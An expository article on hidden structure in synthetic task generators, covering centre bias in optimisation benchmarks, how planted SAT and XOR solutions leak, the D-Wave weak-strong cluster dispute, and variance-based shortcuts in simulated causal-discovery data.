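# Hidden structure in synthetic task generators for AI capability and safety evaluation

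## What is a synthetic task generator, and how can it favour a method?

A synthetic task generator is a computer program, or a language model, that produces test tasks and their correct answers. Researchers use generators to measure what AI systems and other algorithms can do. For example, a generator might write arithmetic questions and compute the sums, or draw random mazes and store the shortest way out of each. Each task with its answer is an *instance*. A benchmark consists of a sample of instances and a rule for marking the responses. Its publisher claims that a high score demonstrates some ability, such as planning or logical deduction, which is called the *intended capability*.

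Generators build tasks by following rules, and those rules can leave patterns in the tasks. If every maze has its exit in the east wall, a program that heads east whenever it can will score well with very little ability to search. It would be wrong to conclude from that score that the program is good at searching.

### Why evaluators generate their tasks

Fixed question sets become less useful over time because their questions and answers can spread online and enter the training data of later models, which may then answer correctly from memory. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a library of generated reasoning tasks for training and testing language models, criticizes existing benchmarks as "fixed in size, quickly memorized, or too noisy". A generator can produce new questions after a model's training has ended.

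*BeyondBench* (2025), another generated benchmark for language models, reports that it can generate more than 10<sup>20</sup> Sudoku puzzles by varying the number of empty cells, permuting the digits and shuffling cell positions. It claims only that this protects against memorising exact instances. Permuting the nine digits turns one Sudoku into 362,880 different-looking grids that can all be solved with the same steps. The large count therefore shows that learning the instances one by one would be hopeless, but it is weak evidence of how much they differ.

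The second attraction is that the answers are known. Sometimes the generator writes the task first and then computes the answer, as *BeyondBench* does for sorting and arithmetic. In other cases it first picks an answer, called a *planted solution*, and builds the task around it. Planting is useful for problems that are slow to solve but quick to check, because the generator never has to solve them.

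Generators also give control over difficulty. *Reasoning Core* (2026), whose tasks include planning, first-order logic and parsing formal grammars, gives each generator a single continuous "difficulty knob" that sets quantities such as proof depth, plan length or number of variables. When a quantity must be a whole number, the program rounds at random, so a setting of 3.4 gives mostly threes and some fours. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used similar parameters to build tasks that people find easy but tedious, and raised the parameters until the leading models of that time failed. *REASONING GYM* has separate parameters for style (variable names, number formats, framing), so a tester can change how a task looks without changing its difficulty.

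### The 2026 case for planted-structure problems

These advantages matter most where ordinary test questions are hardest to find. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) considers systems that combine language models with web search, simulation and other tools to assist physicists. Such a system can look up the solution to a solved problem, but if the problem is unsolved, the tester has nothing to check the response against. Abram proposes generating problems that are hard to solve, easy to verify and adjustable in difficulty. The strongest candidates on his list include "planted-structure problems", in which the tester builds the answer into the problem.

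One of Abram's examples starts from a physical model whose phase diagram (the map of which state the system takes under which conditions) physicists already know. The tester rewrites the model's energy formula in different coordinates or adds terms that make no difference, then asks for the phase boundaries. The answer stays the same, but a literature search for the rewritten formula should find nothing. In another example, the tester produces false conjectures by first constructing a counterexample and then writing a conjecture that it refutes. The tester can also raise the number of qubits or the depth of a circuit step by step to get a curve that shows where an AI system breaks down, which Abram considers far more informative than a single accuracy figure.

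This is an argument about design that Abram has not yet tested. His feasibility test concerned a different kind of task. He extracted 414 proposed research directions from 300 recent quantum physics papers, and no AI system attempted a planted problem. The paper also gives a warning that applies more widely. If a tester plants errors in published derivations by flipping signs at random, an algebraic consistency check will find them without any understanding of the physics. Abram recommends errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong.

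The flipped sign is a small case of *hidden structure*, which is a regularity in the generated instances that carries information about the answer but is not part of the intended capability. The consistency check is a *shortcut*, a procedure that scores well by using hidden structure in place of the intended capability. Both definitions depend on what the benchmark is claimed to measure. If that were the ability to find algebra mistakes, the same check would be a good solution. Similarly, for the disguised physical model, a system that tries standard changes of coordinates until a textbook formula appears is arguably doing physics, and the benchmark's designer has to decide in advance whether that counts as the intended capability.

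### A score belongs to a generator, a method and a scoring rule

Write *G* for the generator, *M* for the method under test and *R* for the *scoring rule*, the function that turns a method's output into a score. The generator draws a task *x* with its answer *y*, the method responds with *M*(*x*), and the rule compares that response with *y*. The expected score is the average over everything *G* might draw:

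$$S(G, M, R) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G}\big[\,R(M(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Testers estimate this average from a finite sample. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, for instance, averaged over 20 sampled tasks per setting unless it stated otherwise. For a model that succeeds half the time, a sample of 20 tasks gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A larger sample reduces that error but doesn't correct for a shortcut, because the estimate converges on *S*, the expected score under this particular generator, and *S* already includes any points gained through the shortcut.

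Ranking one method above another means stating that its *S* is larger. That statement depends on the generator and the rule as well as the method, and changing either can reverse it. Optimisation researchers know a general form of this point as the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no algorithm beats all others over all possible problems. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models*, Ono, Harada and Miura (2026) deliberately generated problems that favour a chosen method. They took two standard search algorithms, a genetic algorithm and differential evolution, and chose one to win. A language model then wrote functions of five variables, and an evolutionary loop kept those on which the chosen algorithm did best against the other. On the resulting problems, the chosen algorithm came out ahead in more than 80% of trials, and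 the procedure worked whichever algorithm was chosen.

Ono and colleagues wanted to learn where each algorithm is weak, and they found that the functions that favour the genetic algorithm are highly sensitive to the scaling of the variables. But the same procedure can be followed with bad intentions, or without any intention to favour an algorithm. An author who adjusts test problems until a new algorithm looks promising is carrying it out by hand.

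### A worked example

The task is to find the minimum of a function on the interval from −100 to 100. For example, f(*x*) = |*x* − *c*| has its minimum at *c*. The task is meant to test search.

Method A never evaluates the function. It starts at 100 and halves its coordinate 20 times, so it ends at 100/2<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.0001, wherever the minimum lies. Method B evaluates the function at 1,000 random points and keeps the best. When the minimum is at 0, the points' distances from it are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the smallest of the 1,000 distances averages 100/1,001, or about 0.1. The average is also about 0.1 when the minimum is at 40.

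When the minimum is at 0, A ends within about 0.0001 of it and B within about 0.1, so A looks a thousand times more accurate. When the minimum is at 40, A misses by 40 and B still misses by about 0.1. The table adds three scoring rules, which differ only in how close an answer must be to count as solved, and a third generator, which draws the minimum at random from the whole interval.

| Minimum at | Method | Typical distance | Solved, within 0.01 | Solved, within 1 | Solved, within 50 |
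|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.0001 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | B | 0.1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | A | 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 40 | B | 0.1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| random | A | 50 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| random | B | 0.1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The hidden structure is the minimum's position at the centre, and A is purely a shortcut that relies on it. Moving the minimum is a *generator intervention*, a change to the generator that removes one regularity without changing the intended task. The *score gap* is the score with a shortcut available minus the score on the same task with the shortcut removed. Under the rule "within 1", moving the minimum from 0 to 40 gives A a score gap of 100 percentage points and B a gap of zero. Under "within 50", both gaps are zero because both methods count as solving the task in either position. A gap of zero can therefore mean either that a method uses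 no shortcut or that the rule is too coarse to detect one.

Fixing the minimum at 40 is a poor repair, because anyone who learns of it can write a method that outputs 40. Only drawing the minimum at random removes the regularity. The random draw also brings back a difference under the loosest rule, because half of the random minima lie more than 50 from the centre.

A tester who suspected the centre could run A as a *shortcut baseline*, a deliberately simple method that uses only one suspected regularity, to see how much of the score that regularity explains. A's output alone would not reveal the shortcut, because the output is correct when the minimum is at 0, and a correct number doesn't show how a method arrived at it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that analyse scientific data. Whether an answer came from the data depends on what the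 system would have answered if the data had been different, and a single run can't show that. The paper proposes pairing each test item with altered versions of the data for which the testers have verified the correct response.

### Centre bias in optimisation benchmarks

Method A looks like a straw man. Published algorithms have behaved much like it, and their authors reported excellent results.

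The algorithms are evolutionary and "nature-inspired" optimisers, which keep a population of candidate solutions, improve it by trial and error, and treat the function as a black box. In 2022 Jakub Kůdela published "A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In an account by his employer, Brno University of Technology, he explains that an older but still widely used test set contains a group of tasks whose best parameter values are all zero. A sound algorithm performs the same wherever the optimum is, but others drift towards zero whatever the task. He called this defect "zero-bias" and had described seven methods with it over three years. Colleagues had already pointed out a discrepancy in two individual publications, but he claimed that the fault was systemic.

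The weakness of the test set was already known. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) had listed optima near the centre of the search domain among the most typical sources of bias, and described shifting them as a popular remedy. But nobody had counted how many algorithms benefited from this bias.

*The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) tests algorithms for centre bias on 13 standard functions in 30 dimensions. Eight of the functions have their optimum exactly at zero, four have it very near zero, and one, Schwefel 2.26, has it at about 421 on a range of −500 to 500. Each algorithm had 20 runs per function, with 50,000 function evaluations per run. Kůdela then shifted every function by 10% of its range, repeated the runs, and divided the shifted error by the unshifted error. A method without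 centre bias should give a ratio near 1. He took the geometric mean of the 13 ratios, which limits the effect of a single chance result, and diagnosed centre bias where the mean exceeded 10.

Of 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022, 47 failed. The earliest of these dated from 2012, and in the last years of the sample biased methods far outnumbered the others among new proposals. The average ratio was 0.97 for differential evolution (1997) and about 74,000 for the Runge Kutta Optimizer (2021). On Rastrigin, which has many local minima, the Runge Kutta Optimizer's error rose from the measurement floor of 0.00000001 to about 30 once the optimum had moved. On Schwefel 2.26, where searching near the centre had never helped, its ratio was 1.17. This result is the most persuasive in the study because it links the method's collapse to the position of the optimum and rules out a general fragility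 under shifting.

The size of the ratios deserves less weight, because it depends heavily on the floor that Kůdela set for errors. The threshold of 10 is also a convention, and a few methods barely cross it (the Jaya Algorithm stands at 11.9) or barely miss it (Moth Search at 8.4). His verdict that further work on biased methods is "an exercise in futility" goes further than the ratios can support. On shifted Rastrigin, the Runge Kutta Optimizer still did better than plain differential evolution, ending at about 30 against 398. The bias may still have been helping it, since a shift of 10% leaves the optimum only a fifth of the way from the centre to the edge. The ratio shows that a score depended on the centre, but it doesn't measure how good the method is without that help.

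*Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (Ambrosini, 2026) shows how the bias changes a ranking. It compares 11 optimisers, each limited to 1,200 evaluations. On eight classical functions with 30 variables, most of them centred, Harris hawks optimization came first with a mean rank of 1.6. After Ambrosini shifted and rotated the functions, it came last of the 11 on every one. Its median result on Rastrigin worsened from 10.5 to 339 (lower is better). A program that picks among several optimisers during a run, including Harris hawks, fell from a mean rank of 2.5 to 9.9.

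Ambrosini shifted and rotated the functions in one step and dropped one function from the second set, so his figures don't show how much of the effect came from position and how much from orientation. They agree with Kůdela's test, in which Harris hawks had a ratio of about 160,000 from shifting alone. An architect who relied on the centred functions would have picked Harris hawks, but in Ambrosini's comparison it came last of the 11 algorithms on all three objectives of a building design problem, where nobody had placed an optimum at the centre.

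Newer suites and better-designed algorithms reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Robustness and Invariance of Hybrid Metaheuristics under Objective Function Transformations* (2025) tested nine hybrid algorithms on functions from a 2017 competition after moving the optima. Many performed drastically worse, while some still converged towards the new position. Ibehej, Tzanetos and colleagues (2025), including Kůdela, studied differential evolution on the main competition suites. On one suite, BBOB, centre-biased variants had a substantial advantage because of where the optima were placed and because many functions resembled a sum of squares. The advantage was greatest with many variables and few evaluations. The effect was much weaker on the functions they selected from the other series, CEC.

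A drop in performance after the optimum is shifted away from the centre does not always indicate bias, because a central optimum can be easier to reach. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024) studied variants of CMA-ES, an optimiser that learns the shape of the function as it samples. In one comparison, all the variants did best with the optimum at the centre, even those biased towards the edges. A modest drop is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, whereas a ratio in the thousands, with no change on the one function that was never centred, is hard to explain any other way.

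In optimisation, anyone who prints the coordinates can see the regularity, but other fields need a purpose-built measure to detect it. One such measure, for benchmarks that ask which variable causes which, is *varsortability*, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the order of the variables by variance agrees with their causal order. In AI safety research, the planted item can be a behaviour. A *model organism* is a language model that researchers train to show a known behaviour so that they can test methods for finding such behaviour.

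### Contamination and wrong labels are different faults

Contamination and wrong labels also make benchmark scores misleading, but they are faults in different parts of the formula. Contamination is a fault in the method *M*, which was trained on the instances and their answers or can look them up during the test. Wrong labels are a fault in *y*, the stored answer. Hidden structure is a fault in the generator *G*. The halving method has no training data and no memory, and every stored answer in the example is correct, yet its score on the centred task is no evidence of search.

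The two faults need different remedies. Fresh instances from the same generator expose a model that has memorised old ones, but they do not help against hidden structure, because each new instance has the same regularity. They also fail to reveal when a model trained on the generator's output has learned its regularities, which the model can do without remembering any single instance. This intermediate case has become common because suites such as *REASONING GYM* and *Reasoning Core* are used for training as well as testing.

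Wrong labels tend to lower the scores of methods that deserve good ones. Abram describes a benchmark in which a system must reproduce published results. If the paper contains a mistake and the system corrects it, the benchmark counts the correction as a failure. If the task is to find a planted error and the system reports a genuine one that the tester overlooked, an automatic marker records a false alarm. Hidden structure, by contrast, raises the scores of methods that lack the capability being tested. A benchmark with both faults can give a weak method and a strong one nearly the same score.

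## When does planting a solution give the solution away?

A planted solution to a logic problem is harder to spot than an optimum at the centre of a search range, because it is spread over thousands of constraints, none of which reveals it alone. But the way the generator picks the constraints can still give the solution away. For *satisfiability* problems, computer scientists and physicists have worked out how much this reveals and how far a better generator can reduce it.

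A satisfiability problem, or SAT instance, consists of variables that can be true or false and clauses that restrict them. In 3-SAT, the most studied version, every clause contains three *literals*, each a variable or its negation, and at least one must be true. The clause "*a* or not *b* or *c*" rules out one of the eight combinations of its variables, the one where *a* is false, *b* is true and *c* is false. The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the clauses, but nobody knows an efficient method that finds a satisfying assignment whenever one exists.

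### Random benchmarks before planting

Random SAT instances misled researchers even without planted solutions. In 1979 Allen Goldberg reported that a standard backtracking procedure solves them quickly on average, which was surprising because theorists considered SAT hard. His average was correct, but it reflected his generator more than the difficulty of SAT. John Franco and Marvin Paull replied in 1983 that a random guess would almost always satisfy the instances in his distribution. Goldberg's clauses had no fixed length and tended to be long. Suppose that each of 100 variables is equally likely to appear in a clause plain, negated or not at all. The clause then has about 67 literals, and a random assignment makes all of them false with a probability of (2/3)<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.5 in a billion billion.

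In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque showed where harder instances lie by fixing the clause length at three and varying the number of clauses per variable. Formulas with few clauses per variable have many solutions, while in those with many clauses a backtracking solver soon runs into contradictions and can report that no solution exists. The hardest formulas are in between, near the density at which random formulas stop having solutions, which later work puts at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

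Formulas near the boundary between satisfiable and unsatisfiable are awkward for testing a solver that can find solutions but cannot prove that there are none. If it fails, the tester doesn't know whether the solver was weak or the formula had no solution. In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore describe the usual remedy of filtering out unsatisfiable formulas with a second solver that can prove unsatisfiability. But such solvers are slow near the boundary, so filtering restricts the test to small or easy formulas. Planting a solution guarantees that the formula is satisfiable, so no filter is needed.

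### How naive planting leaks

The obvious way to plant a solution is to pick a random assignment, then draw random three-literal clauses and reject every clause that the assignment violates. Each literal in a clause is either true or false under the planted assignment, which makes eight patterns. The generator rejects the pattern with three false literals, leaving the other seven equally likely. One of the seven has three true literals, three have two, and three have one, so 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 of their 21 literals are true. A literal therefore agrees with the planted assignment 4/7 of the time, or 57%, compared with 50% in an unplanted formula.

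This suggests a shortcut baseline that does no searching at all. For each variable, count how often it appears plain and how often negated, and choose the more frequent form. With *d* clauses per variable, a variable occurs 3*d* times on average. Count +1 for each occurrence that agrees with its planted value and −1 for each that disagrees. The total has a mean of 3*d*/7 and a standard deviation of 12√*d*/7, and the vote is right when the total is positive. By the normal approximation,

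$$P(\text{vote is right}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{4}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 70% at 4.2 clauses per variable and about 87% at 20. To recover every variable, the density has to grow slowly with the size of the formula. *Subsampled Power Iteration* (2014) gives the requirement for complete recovery under naive planting as on the order of *n* log *n* clauses for *n* variables.

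A vote that is right for 70% of the variables doesn't solve the formula, but the same bias can also guide a search. An assignment that agrees with the planted one on a share *s* of the variables violates a random clause with probability (1 − *s*³)/7. In a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,200 clauses, an assignment violates about 525 clauses at 50% agreement and about 394 at 70%. A local search changes one variable at a time and favours changes that reduce the number of violated clauses, so it tends to move towards the planted solution.

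The leak helps only methods that use it. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore ran two backtracking solvers, zChaff and Satz, on naively planted formulas with up to 3,000 variables and between 20 and 60 clauses per variable. zChaff needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer branching decisions than on unplanted formulas of the same density, while Satz needed about as many as on the unplanted ones. Satz chooses its variables carefully but always tries the value "false" first, so it does not use the majority and reaches the planted assignment at a random point in its search. Testing the generator with Satz alone would therefore have missed the leak.

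### Balancing the literals

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore proposed hiding two solutions, the planted assignment and its complement, in which every variable has the opposite value. The generator rejects a clause if either assignment violates it, so it drops both the pattern with three true literals and the one with three false. The six remaining patterns have 9 true literals out of 18, so the majority vote no longer helps to find a solution.

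On these formulas, zChaff did nearly as badly as on unplanted ones. For WalkSAT, a local search that mixes greedy and random changes, they were just as hard as unplanted formulas up to the density where unplanted formulas stop having solutions. They were much easier when the researchers started WalkSAT from an assignment that already agreed with one of the two solutions on 75% of the variables. The two attractions thus cancel at the midpoint between the solutions but not away from it.

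A year later, Jia, Moore and Strain reported in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that this was also the method's weakness. Once a few variables happen to match one of the two solutions, their neighbours start to match it too, and WalkSAT's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the formula. They went back to planting a single assignment, but made their generator less likely to keep a clause the more of its literals that assignment makes true. The probability of keeping a clause with *k* true literals is proportional to *q*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *q* is less than 1.

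The right value of *q* follows from counting. Three patterns have one true literal and two false, each with weight *q* and a surplus of −1. Three have two true and one false, with weight *q*² and a surplus of +1. One pattern has three true literals, with weight *q*³ and a surplus of +3. True and false literals balance when

$$-3q + 3q^2 + 3q^3 = 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q^2 + q = 1,$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.618. About 57% of the clauses then have exactly one true literal, compared with 43% under naive planting.

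With this value, Jia and colleagues found the formulas about as hard for zChaff as unplanted ones. WalkSAT's median running time grew exponentially at 5.5 clauses per variable. Survey propagation, a method from statistical physics that passes numerical messages about likely values between clauses and variables, failed at 4.25 clauses per variable, as it does on unplanted formulas. It solved naively planted formulas up to about 5.6 clauses per variable and formulas with two complementary solutions up to about 4.8.

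Jia and colleagues also tried values of *q* below 0.618, which make literals disagree with the planted assignment more often than they agree. They called these formulas deceptive, and at high enough densities they were even harder for WalkSAT. With *q* = 0.4, WalkSAT could not solve formulas of only 200 variables above about 5 clauses per variable. But deceptive formulas also leak information about the planted assignment. At *q* = 0.3, a literal agrees with it only 42% of the time, so at 5.5 clauses per variable a solver could take the *minority* value for each variable and be right about 74% of the time. That is slightly better than the majority vote does on naively planted formulas of the same density. The setting that looks hardest in a test with WalkSAT is therefore a poor choice if solver developers can read the generator's code.

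Balanced formulas have a subtler regularity. In an unplanted formula, two literals from the same clause have the same truth value under a given assignment half of the time. Under the planted assignment, the share is 1/3 with two complementary solutions and 38% with *q* = 0.618. Pairs of literals therefore still carry information about the answer, although counts of single literals do not. Such repairs often remove one regularity and leave another, as also happens in simulations for causal discovery.

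### Quiet planting

How much a remaining regularity matters depends on the formula's density. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, asked when a planted instance is statistically the same as a random one that happens to have a solution. They called planting *quiet* when this holds.

Their main example is graph colouring, where a solver must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The generator gives each point a random colour and then draws links only between points of different colours. Because the colours are interchangeable, a link does not reveal either point's colour. The researchers express this as a condition on belief propagation, a simpler relative of survey propagation. On unplanted instances, belief propagation must settle on messages that give every colour the same probability.

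Quiet planting also requires a low enough density of links. As links are added, the valid colourings split into many separate clusters, one of which contains the planted colouring. Below a critical density, planted and random graphs share every property that holds with near certainty in large graphs. Above it, the planted cluster holds more colourings than all the others combined, and the two kinds of graph differ. At still higher densities, only the planted cluster remains.

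A difference between the ensembles doesn't always help a solver. With *c* colours, belief propagation starts moving towards the planted colouring only when the average number of links per point exceeds (*c* − 1)², which is 16 for five colours. At densities below this limit but too high for unplanted graphs to have a colouring, Krzakala and Zdeborová tried several leading algorithms on planted graphs, and none found a colouring in polynomial time. With three colours, this hard range disappears and planted instances are easy at every density.

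Ordinary random SAT does not meet the condition on belief propagation, so these results did not apply to it. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, restored the condition by weighting the clauses, and *q* = 0.618 is one of the weightings that work for 3-SAT. The table gives the densities they calculated, in clauses per variable, for formulas with three to six literals per clause.

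| Literals per clause | Balancing *q* | Planting is quiet up to | Unplanted formulas lose their solutions at | Belief propagation finds the planted region above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0.839 | 8.40 | 9.93 | 10.91 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 19.30 | 21.12 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 0.966 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 111.1 |

For 3-SAT, the density in the last column can be calculated from the pairs of literals in a clause. Let *x* be the probability that two literals in a clause have the same truth value, minus the probability that they differ. With balanced literals, Krzakala and colleagues' formula for this density reduces to 1/(6*x*²). At *q* = 0.618, *x* is −0.236 and the density is 2.99. For two complementary solutions, *x* is −1/3 and the density is only 1.5.

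Jia and colleagues had found balanced 3-SAT exponentially hard, but according to Krzakala and colleagues it is easy at every density for simulated annealing (a local search that also accepts some changes for the worse, but fewer as it goes on) and for belief propagation. Below 2.99 clauses per variable, the formulas are so sparse that these methods find some solution quickly, and above that density they converge on the planted solution. The earlier experiments covered WalkSAT, survey propagation and backtracking solvers, but no method that weights assignments the way the generator weights clauses, which Krzakala and colleagues recommend for finding the planted region. A developer who knows the generator's recipe can therefore search with this weighting, which the solvers in the original test could not do.

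Formulas with four literals per clause do have a hard range, from 9.93 to 10.91 clauses per variable. In that range, all the solutions lie in the planted cluster, and neither local search nor message passing should find it in reasonable time. The calculations rest on the cavity method from statistical physics. Mathematicians have confirmed the method's results for some problems but not in general, and Krzakala and colleagues call their own results "presumably-exact conjectures". The results also concern very large formulas, so they don't guarantee that a particular quietly planted formula with 200 variables looks random.

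### Planted XOR equations

A generator can also remove the pair regularity by allowing only clauses with an odd number of true literals. Of the eight truth patterns, this allows the three with one true literal and the one with three. Half of the literals in these four patterns are true, and half of the pairs have matching truth values, so only all three literals taken together carry information about the solution.

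If true is written as 1 and false as 0, such a clause is an equation that fixes whether the sum of its three variables is odd or even. This is called an exclusive or (XOR) constraint. These equations give a local search little guidance, because changing any one variable in an equation switches it between satisfied and violated, whatever the values of the other two.

Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, generalized the progression from single literals to pairs to triples. They define the *distribution complexity* *r* of a planting method as the size of the smallest group of positions in a clause whose truth values together carry information about the planted assignment. It is 1 for naive planting, 2 for both balanced methods and 3 for XOR equations in three variables. With *n* variables, the known general algorithms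 need roughly *n*<sup>*r*/2</sup> clauses, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million variables and *r* = 3, that is about a billion clauses, or 1,000 per variable.

Feldman and colleagues also proved lower bounds of this kind for *statistical algorithms*, which use the clauses only through averages over them. This class includes many standard techniques, such as simulated annealing and most approaches to convex optimisation. It excludes Gaussian elimination, which adds pairs of XOR equations that share a variable to cancel that variable, and repeats this step to solve the whole system in time roughly proportional to the cube of its size.

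So the same instances are extremely hard for search methods and almost trivial for elimination. Kowalsky, Albash and colleagues (2021) compared search methods in *3-Regular 3-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers*. They generated systems in which every equation has three variables and every variable appears in three equations, and solved them by elimination to make sure the solution was unique. They then converted the systems into the standard input format of optimisation hardware, which adds one auxiliary variable per equation, and estimated how long each solver needs to find the exact solution with 99% probability.

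Every solver took exponential time. The paper's own program used parallel tempering (a search that runs many copies at different "temperatures" and swaps them), and it became ten times slower for about every 40 variables added. The best solver, which ran 327,680 copies of a search at once on a graphics processor, became ten times slower for about every 58, but it worked on the original equations while the others solved the converted version. If the fitted rate for parallel tempering held, going from 500 to 1,000 variables would multiply its running time by more than a trillion, while elimination's would grow about eightfold.

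Whether elimination counts as a shortcut depends on the intended capability. Kowalsky and colleagues wanted to compare general-purpose optimisers, and for that purpose a linear-algebra routine would exploit a feature that few practical problems share. But if a benchmark for "solving hard logic problems" accepts any program, a contestant who recognises the equations is entitled to solve them. Feldman and colleagues note that replacing a small fraction of the constraints with random ones makes a planted problem resistant to such algebraic attacks. However, the planted assignment may then no longer satisfy every constraint. Krzakala and colleagues keep the assignment valid by instead allowing a small share of clauses with two true literals. They considered such formulas to be among the hardest satisfiable benchmarks known at the time.

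### The quantum-annealing dispute

A generator can also plant an obstacle that favours one machine. This happened in a widely discussed test of quantum annealers, which represent variables as superconducting circuits and let them settle into a low-energy state, where the energy represents the function to minimise. Simulated annealing has to climb over an energy barrier to leave a poor solution, but a quantum annealer can tunnel through the barrier if it is narrow enough.

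Denchev, Boixo and colleagues (2015), in *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?*, built instances at Google with tall, narrow energy barriers. The basic unit is a pair of eight-variable clusters, matched to the cells of a D-Wave 2X chip. A strong bias pushes every variable in one cluster down, and a weaker bias of 0.44 pushes every variable in the other up. Four links of strength 1 connect the clusters and lower the energy when the variables they join agree. The weak cluster first settles upward, following its own bias, and can get stuck there. Turning all eight of its variables down raises the bias energy by 2 × 8 × 0.44 = 7.04 units and lowers the link energy by 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 units, so the best solution has both clusters pointing down. A search that turns the variables one at a time has to break at least eight of the weak cluster's sixteen internal links on the way,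 adding 2 units of energy each, to reach a state only 0.96 units lower, while the chip can turn all eight variables together. Larger instances connect many such pairs through their strong clusters, with random signs.

On the largest instances, with 945 variables, the D-Wave machine was about 180 million times faster than simulated annealing on a single processor core. This figure was repeated more widely than the qualifications that Denchev and colleagues attached to it. They wrote that they had engineered the problem to make simulated annealing fail, and that nobody could claim a quantum speedup from the results because other classical algorithms solved most such instances faster than the D-Wave machine. One of those algorithms merges groups of four variables into one large variable, so the barrier never forms. Denchev and colleagues expected these algorithms to become ineffective on future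 chips with denser connections.

In *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems*, Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tested this wider field of competitors on Google's own instances, except for one method, which ran on newly generated instances without the chip's defective cells. They separated algorithms designed around the cluster structure from generic ones, because they thought it somewhat unfair to let a programmer exploit the design of the test. The D-Wave machine scaled better with problem size than simulated annealing and a related classical method, but worse than the tailored algorithms and a generic method that moves groups of variables together.

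The generic method's result is more informative because the method was not written for these clusters. But it too benefited from the instances. Mandrà and colleagues point out that it works well on the chip's sparse network of connections and would be less efficient on a dense one. They also found that the random links between clusters create wide barriers, which tunnelling doesn't help with, and that these barriers become more common as instances grow. Extrapolating loosely, they expected the machine's scaling to change at about 2,000 variables.

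Both groups accepted that the machine beat simulated annealing on these instances and that better classical methods existed. It was unclear whether the advantage would carry over to problems not designed around the chip. Denchev and colleagues simulated quantum annealing on one such problem, which is to divide a list of random numbers into two sets with nearly equal sums. They found that the simulation scaled better than simulated annealing, but the available hardware could not yet represent the problem.

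Kowalsky and colleagues later compared solvers on the planted XOR equations, and the newer D-Wave Advantage scaled worst. Its chip lacks the connections the equations require, so each variable had to occupy several qubits, and the largest instances that fitted had about 256 variables. Google's clusters, by contrast, had exactly matched the cells of the earlier D-Wave chip. A D-Wave machine's rank in each comparison therefore reflects how well the instances fit its wiring as well as how well it optimises.

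Developers still use the XOR family to present new solvers. *VeloxQ* (2025) introduces a solver of the same name and reports that the solver is competitive with other physics-inspired programs "for this planted-instance family". One competitor's solutions fell almost 15% short of the optimum on the largest instances. The paper compares search programs, but Gaussian elimination would solve the underlying equations exactly at any of these sizes.

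## Why did sorting variables by variance match specialised causal discovery algorithms?

In causal discovery, a method that did little more than sort variables by their variance matched the leading algorithms of its time. Gaussian elimination, which beats search on planted XOR equations, is by contrast a complete method for solving them.

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables cause which. The result is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which an arrow marks a direct cause and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The variables in a DAG therefore have a *causal order*, in which every cause comes before its effects. Scientists want to use causal discovery where experiments would be costly, unethical or impossible. But they rarely know the true graph behind a real dataset with many variables, so they mostly test the algorithms on simulated data.

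The usual generator draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random weight, and computes each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise. It shuffles the variables so that their order in the dataset reveals nothing about the graph, and it keeps the graph as the correct answer.

### A causal order in the variances

Take the chain X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>2</sub> → X<sub>3</sub>, with a weight of 1.5 on both arrows and a noise variance of 1 for every variable. Then

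$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1)=1,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(X_2)=1.5^2\cdot 1+1=3.25,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(X_3)=1.5^2\cdot 3.25+1\approx 8.31.$$

Each variable inherits its cause's variation, amplified in this example, and adds its own noise. Sorting the variables by variance therefore gives the causal order, and ordinary regression then identifies the arrows. Regressing X<sub>3</sub> on the two variables before it gives a weight of 1.5 for X<sub>2</sub> and about zero for X<sub>1</sub>, so the only arrow into X<sub>3</sub> comes from X<sub>2</sub>.

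The sort works only in suitable units. If X<sub>1</sub> is a length and someone records it in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100 and the sort puts it last, although the causal relationships haven't changed. Even when variables share the same units, effects don't always vary more than their causes. A darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target, but the dart's distance from the target may well vary less than the player's distance from the board when both are measured in centimetres.

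The darts example comes from Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, who introduced varsortability to measure how far the two orders agree. For *d* variables,

$$v=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\sum_{(i\to j)\in E^k}\mathrm{inc}\big(\mathrm{Var}(X_i),\mathrm{Var}(X_j)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\sum_{(i\to j)\in E^k}1}.$$

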